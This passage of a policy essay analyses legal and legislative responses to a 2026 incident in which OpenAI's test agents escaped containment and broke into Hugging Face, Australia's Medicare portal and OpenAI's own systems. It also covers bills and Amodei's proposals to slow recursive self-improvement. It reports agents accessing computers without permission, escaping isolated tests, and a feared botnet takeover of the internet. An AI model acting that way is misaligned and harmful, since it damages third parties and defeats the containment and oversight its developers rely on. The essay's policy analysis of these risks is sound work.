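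The harder part of a negligence case would be showing a kind of loss that courts compensate. Courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm, as a16z's lawyers pointed out during the debate over SB 1047, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent design of software.

A claim also needs someone to bring it, and Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead wants $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the models did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Not suing may well be sensible for the company, but it means no court will decide, in a case brought by the main victim, what reasonable care in testing looks like.

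The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first public one of its kind. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI violated California's hacking statute. It sued under the state's unfair-competition law, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. It does not ask for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

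A 2025 California statute, AB 316, helps LASST by barring a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. It alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST also has to persuade a judge that it can sue even though nobody accessed its computers.

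If LASST won, the court would order OpenAI not to access other people's computers without permission or cause its agents to do so. Because the order would be in place before the next incident, it is as close to a preventive rule as a private lawsuit is likely to get. But it would mostly repeat what the hacking laws already prohibit, with heavier consequences for disobedience. It would not specify how OpenAI should isolate a test or when it should stop one, and it would not bind Anthropic, Meta or Google.

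### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an advantage over prosecutors, because a business practice can be unfair even if no one intended harm. The FTC has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. It can also act against companies that mislead people, for example about how carefully they test. The law that gives the FTC these powers is the first on Perault's list of existing protections, so this case is a fair test of the advice to rely on it.

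In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. This power to demand documents matters because governments otherwise had little right to information about such incidents. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its incidents, *Media Monitor* reports, since the state laws on frontier models require reports only of much more serious ones.

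The commission may have difficulty proving a violation because Hugging Face is a business, and the commission would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers or a promise that OpenAI broke. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It more often gets an order that governs the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. In data-security cases, these orders have required a written security program and regular outside assessments, often for 20 years.

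An order like that would be a development rule for one company, written after a breach. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). So a government that relies on existing law may still regulate development case by case, through settlements that other developers have to interpret. A start-up would probably prefer a short statute it could read in advance.

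### Australia's response

Australia had chosen to rely mostly on its existing laws. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the national AI plan, describes them as strong and largely "technology-neutral". The Medicare breach was a hard test of that policy because the government itself was the victim.

The response so far has been political more than legal. Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and raised it with Sam Altman, and that officials were checking whether three other government systems had been affected. OpenAI apologized and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises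 for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee and described new security measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

OpenAI does not deserve all the blame for the slow handling. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. A rule requiring developers to notify their victims would not have fixed those delays.

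Australia was already moving toward AI regulation when its government learned of the breach. On July 15, two months earlier, Albanese had promised "clear, consistent and mandatory" national standards for AI in an address at the University of Sydney (2026). The committee that questioned Kwon was already reviewing whether existing law was adequate, with a deadline of November 30, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The breach gave both efforts an example that voters could understand.

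All these responses come after a break-in. Prosecutors can punish it if they can prove intent, victims can recover some losses if they sue, the FTC can investigate and impose conditions, and a prime minister can demand an apology. None of them required OpenAI to isolate its agents properly before the test, to stop the test when agents first reached the internet, or to have an outsider check the arrangements.

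### If an internal test counts as use

Defenders of the "regulating math" argument can reasonably reply that an internal test is itself a use of a model. OpenAI was the user, and the harm came from what it did with the model. Howard had taken roughly this position before the incident, and even Toh writes of risky "uses".

This preserves the claim that harm happens at the point of use, but it changes what the claim rules out. Perault's use rules prohibit harmful acts and punish people who commit them. A rule that tells a developer how to contain a test before anything has gone wrong is a development rule, whatever its supporters call it. Someone who accepts such a rule no longer holds that the law should leave the building and testing of models alone.

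The distinction between running a model and computing its weights is also hard to maintain. OpenAI found that its agents had first reached the internet without permission during reinforcement learning runs, in which models act while they are being trained. Howard would let the law apply when a developer connects a model to outside systems during training, but OpenAI had not meant to connect these models to anything, so a duty triggered by a deliberate connection would not have covered them. To cover them, the duty would have to include how well the developer isolates the training environment, and it would then apply to training itself.

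A second reply is that a duty to contain tests regulates conduct, not mathematics. This is correct, just as a rule that a laboratory must keep a virus in a sealed room does not regulate biology. But guarding weights against theft, testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety plan are also conduct, and they make up most of what the state laws and SB 1047 asked for. If rules on conduct are acceptable, the "regulating math" argument applies to very few of the rules that people have used it against.

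### What moved OpenAI to change

The most interesting reply is that OpenAI changed its practice without any new law. By its own account, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs, built more isolated test environments and used much more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. It also delayed its next model, Astra. These steps must have been expensive, and they are evidence that a company with a reputation to protect will spend money on safety.

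Advisor Perspectives' opinion piece *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) blames "human failures all around" and treats this as somewhat reassuring because people can correct their own mistakes. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, so any developer has a selfish reason to keep its tests contained.

Liability probably had less to do with these changes than publicity, which came first. OpenAI announced most of them on August 26, two days after Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena and a month before LASST sued. Executives may also have had the threat of lawsuits in mind.

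Publicity can deter a developer only if the public learns about its incidents. The wiki and RubyGems incidents came to light because outside researchers investigated, and Hugging Face had caught the intruder in its systems before OpenAI knew the intruder was its own. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay for only one harmful incident in five did not buy a $2 million safeguard. A company that expects most escapes to stay private has much the same incentive to skip safeguards. This is an argument for a duty to notify victims, which would make reputation a stronger deterrent and place very little burden on an honest company.

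The changes may not last. MacCarthy and Beier describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if all slowed down but fears that its rivals won't. OpenAI could tolerate a delay in August, when it was under scrutiny and its rivals had embarrassments of their own. Nothing requires it to accept another next year, though some bills now before Congress would cover internal use.

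Even if these replies are accepted, a narrower version of the argument is still respectable. The break-in supports duties to contain dangerous tests, stop them when containment fails and tell victims promptly. It doesn't support requiring a license to train models or capping training compute, because the failure was in how OpenAI ran and monitored its agents.

Opponents could also fairly object to the cost of such duties. A containment rule for anyone testing hacking agents would cover university laboratories and small security firms as well as OpenAI. A compute threshold would exempt them, but a capable open-weight model can also break out of a badly built test at a small firm. The original argument that development should be left unregulated is much harder to defend, because in this case the law placed no requirements on OpenAI until its agents were inside another company's servers.

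## Proposals in 2026 to limit capabilities and the pace of AI research

OpenAI chose to delay its largest training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would let the government order such a delay, or would forbid some models altogether. California, New York and Illinois currently require plans and reports but let companies decide whether to train or release a model.

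The 2026 proposals also fit the phrase "regulating math" better than the earlier rules do. A limit on how fast a company may improve its models could stop it from running a calculation, which a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't do.

### Four bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit a whole class of systems.

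| Bill | What the government could stop | Who would check the models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models it finds dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model it has not approved | Independent organizations | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Release of models it finds unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
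| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced development during a pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they took its core from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation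 for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version drops the July bill's preemption of state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Federal reviews are currently voluntary. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He also said he was glad that the biggest companies were asking for regulation, a remark that would alarm people who worry about regulatory capture.

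The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face intrusion. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

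The draft's most unusual provision would give CAISI, the federal office that tests models, power over the pace of research. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

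The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall nearly fivefold over those 18 months.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover systems already in use. If that is right, the bill has a fault critics found in early compute thresholds, since it was meant to prohibit a future danger but would also cover current products. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

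None of these bills is close to passing. In September, senators expected no movement on any of the AI bills then before them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Bills that have not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, though with Democrats in control of both houses. Some Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would also let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

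### Amodei's two essays

When Dario Amodei mocked the "regulating math" slogan in 2024, he conceded that the models of the time posed little serious risk. By September 2026 he no longer thought so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

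Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behavior researchers needed to study. Current models show it, and he believed an extra year or two before they reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

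On November 30 he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for a federal law. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) summarizes them. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or start using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
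- The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do at some banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

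The fourth principle targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human work. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own, with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks AI may be capable of it soon. The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

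Anthropic adopted a much shorter version for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it during that time. The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can drop them.

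### When the use is the research

Perault's division between use and development assumes that someone uses a finished model to do something harmful, and that the law can punish it. Recursive self-improvement does not fit this assumption. The developer itself uses the model to write code, run experiments and pick the best results, all of which is legal and injures nobody at the time. Any harm would come from a later model whose faults nobody noticed because people had stopped doing the work that might have revealed them.

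Punishing the developer afterward would not help much either. The damage could be far larger than the company's assets (Shavell's judgment-proof problem), and a developer racing its rivals may think the risk worth taking. A rule that prevents this harm has to apply to the research.

A supporter of the "regulating math" argument could answer, as with the Hugging Face test, that a waiting period is a rule about use, since it restricts what a company may do with a model it has already trained. But the waiting period would also determine how fast the company may build its next model, which Perault did not want the law to regulate.

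The more serious doubt is whether the danger is real. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the amount of code is a weak measure of progress. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes better evidence, from a test in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. However, the comparison covered only one problem and two people, and such results don't show when AI could do all of the research.

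Casado wants evidence of a new kind of risk before lawmakers depart from existing rules, and nobody has yet observed full recursive self-improvement. The counterargument is that lawmakers may not get a second chance, since they can't easily correct a system that people no longer understand or control. This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden but a much weaker one for burdensome precautions, so a great deal depends on how burdensome these rules would be.

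### What would count as self-improvement

Ben Lorica, a data scientist who would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, isn't sure what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit without a clear definition of the term. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs experiments and selects the best results.

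This is a strong objection to Casar's idea of banning self-improvement. Every frontier company uses coding agents, and Amodei's two extremes differ only in degree. Banning the whole spectrum would prohibit ordinary software engineering. If a legislature banned only the far end, companies could argue that a person was still involved somewhere.

A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on the age of the model doing the work, and much less on the kind of work. Under Amodei's proposal, a coding agent could improve the training pipeline if it ran on last year's model, but not on one finished last week. Inspectors could check this from records of which model ran on which computers.

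The proposed law would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them qualified. Someone would also have to decide what counts as safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and usually more useful. Evaluators inside the company could judge such cases better than a court could months later, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

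Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, is more favorable to some of the other proposed rules on AI development. He thinks short delays to finish safety tests are a reasonable compromise, and he finds rules on securing the training environment the least controversial of all. But he doubts proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research, since customers would not find out what the model does with access to a laboratory's training systems.

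### How much a waiting period slows research

A laboratory can keep working with its older model during a waiting period. Suppose its researchers complete *a* units of work a day with the old model and *b* units with the new one. A wait of *w* days then reduces their output by *w*(*b* − *a*) units, which would take *w*(1 − *a*/*b*) days to make up at the new model's speed.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
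|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is strong, and only slightly when a new model helps just a little. In the extreme case, the new model can do months of research overnight and the old one contributes almost nothing. New generations could then arrive about four times a year under a 90-day wait, or 26 times a year under a 14-day one.

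Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. He considers even that estimate generous, because it holds only if no progress happens during the waits. If research goes twice as fast with each new model, the formula halves the gain to 42 days.

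Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, six such waits would add 360 to 540 days, which is near the lower end of the extra year or two he hoped for in his first essay. The wait Anthropic has adopted would fall far short of that.

Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position makes more sense if delaying alone would mostly let a less careful company take the lead. Either way, a 14-day wait does very little to protect the public. It is mainly useful as a trial, because Anthropic can find out whether its staff can separate safety work from capability work before a legislature requires every frontier developer to do so.

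In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits. But Mowshowitz thinks that the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still "woefully inadequate", and that a race to match them therefore does not justify a race to build more powerful models.

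### Capture and the antitrust suit

Anthropic makes some of the world's most capable models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is asking the government to slow the whole industry down. To a16z, this is regulatory capture. Doubts about Anthropic's sincerity predate the essays. In June, when the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

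The critics' best evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He concluded that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns.

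Six weeks later, in his second essay, Amodei asked for powers to block both training and release. He may have changed his mind on the merits, or he may have been responding to the criticism and the midterm elections. Nobody has to comply with an essay, so a better test of Anthropic's intentions will be which bill it supports when Congress has several to choose from.

The proposed wait would be a poor tool for regulatory capture. It applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier. The leader's lead would shrink while it waited, because a company in second place could use a new model immediately if it only caught up with the leader's. Anthropic also gave up at least six weeks on its next model, and Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

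Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh. Investors may have expected rules that would protect the company, or been relieved that it was being careful, but one morning's share price isn't enough to show which.

Competitors who slow down together can also be accused of violating antitrust law. On September 18, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The theory has some legal basis, because customers get worse products for their money if rival companies agree to improve them more slowly, and American antitrust law treats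 such agreements severely.

But the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and courts do not infer one just because competitors say similar things. According to Parekh, Sam Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft all endorsed Amodei's plan within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The quick endorsements could reflect a private deal, but they could equally come from executives who had read the same essay and did not want to look reckless.

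Amodei had already acknowledged in his first essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

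A statute would be safer for the companies than either. A company that waits 90 days because the law requires it has made no agreement with anyone, and antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. Companies that agree to slow down together risk lawsuits, but if they ask Congress to require the slowdown, they can be accused of regulatory capture. The request alone doesn't make that accusation correct, because it depends on whom the rule would hurt.

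### What delay forgoes

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for light regulation. Its scholars usually point to the internet, which grew in the 1990s with few rules written for it in advance. They would rather correct harms as they appear than make developers seek permission. In their view, the main harm from delay is invisible because it consists of products and discoveries that arrive late or never.

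Amodei acknowledges that slowing AI research would delay its benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

There seems to be no good estimate of the benefits lost by delaying advanced AI for a few months, but a rough calculation shows which assumptions matter. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and one 90-day wait postponed the whole benefit by 90 days, the wait would lead to about 1.5 million additional deaths. It would prevent as many deaths on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.02 percentage points, counting only people alive today.

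This calculation probably overstates the harm of a delay. A waiting period would stop a company from using its new model to build the next one, but not from selling it to hospitals and drug companies, and research could continue with the older model in the meantime. The benefit is much less certain, because a delay lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time well, and nobody can measure a change of 0.02 percentage points in the risk of so rare an event. People who agree with Häggström will readily accept a 90-day wait, but those who think the danger is negligible will object to even a short one.

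Delay could also shrink the United States' lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months. If an American company trained two frontier models a year and each wait set it back 45 days, it would lose three months a year, a quarter to a half of that lead. Amodei would offset this with tighter controls on chip exports and thinks the lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. That seems plausible for a year or so. After that, the policy depends on the export controls working or on China slowing down too.

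### Licensing, waiting periods and bans

Requiring a license to release a model may hardly slow AI research. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a company waiting for approval could still use the model internally to build the next one. It might even do so more, because it wouldn't need computers to serve the model to customers. A license covers this kind of self-improvement only if the company must get it before using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before internal use.

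Licensing also favors established laboratories the most. Suppose a review takes three months. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $60 million before it earns anything, while a large company keeps selling its previous model. Large companies also get to know the reviewers. An exemption for small developers would stop helping a start-up once it trained a frontier model, which is when it would most need the revenue.

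As the table above shows, a waiting period slows research moderately and adjusts automatically to the level of danger. It also burdens newcomers the least, if it applies only to models more capable than everyone else's.

Bans slow research the most, at least where governments can enforce them. Their effect on competition is harder to predict. A ban on going beyond a fixed level of capability would let weaker companies catch up with the leaders, who would then have to compete on price. A limit on the rate of growth would keep weaker companies behind. If one company's models are twice as good as another's by some measure, and the law lets each improve by at most 50% a year, the leader's will still be twice as good a decade later. The SAFE AI draft would allow growth limits, so its regulator would have to set looser ones for companies that are behind to let them catch up.

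California may face these choices before Congress does. On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models in research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The government could also limit capabilities directly. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

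A limit on the share of computing that a company can use for research might burden small companies more than large ones. A company with a hundred million customers has plenty of other work for its computers. A start-up with no product yet uses nearly all of its computing for research, so it would have to leave much of that computing idle or stay behind the frontier, where the limit wouldn't apply.
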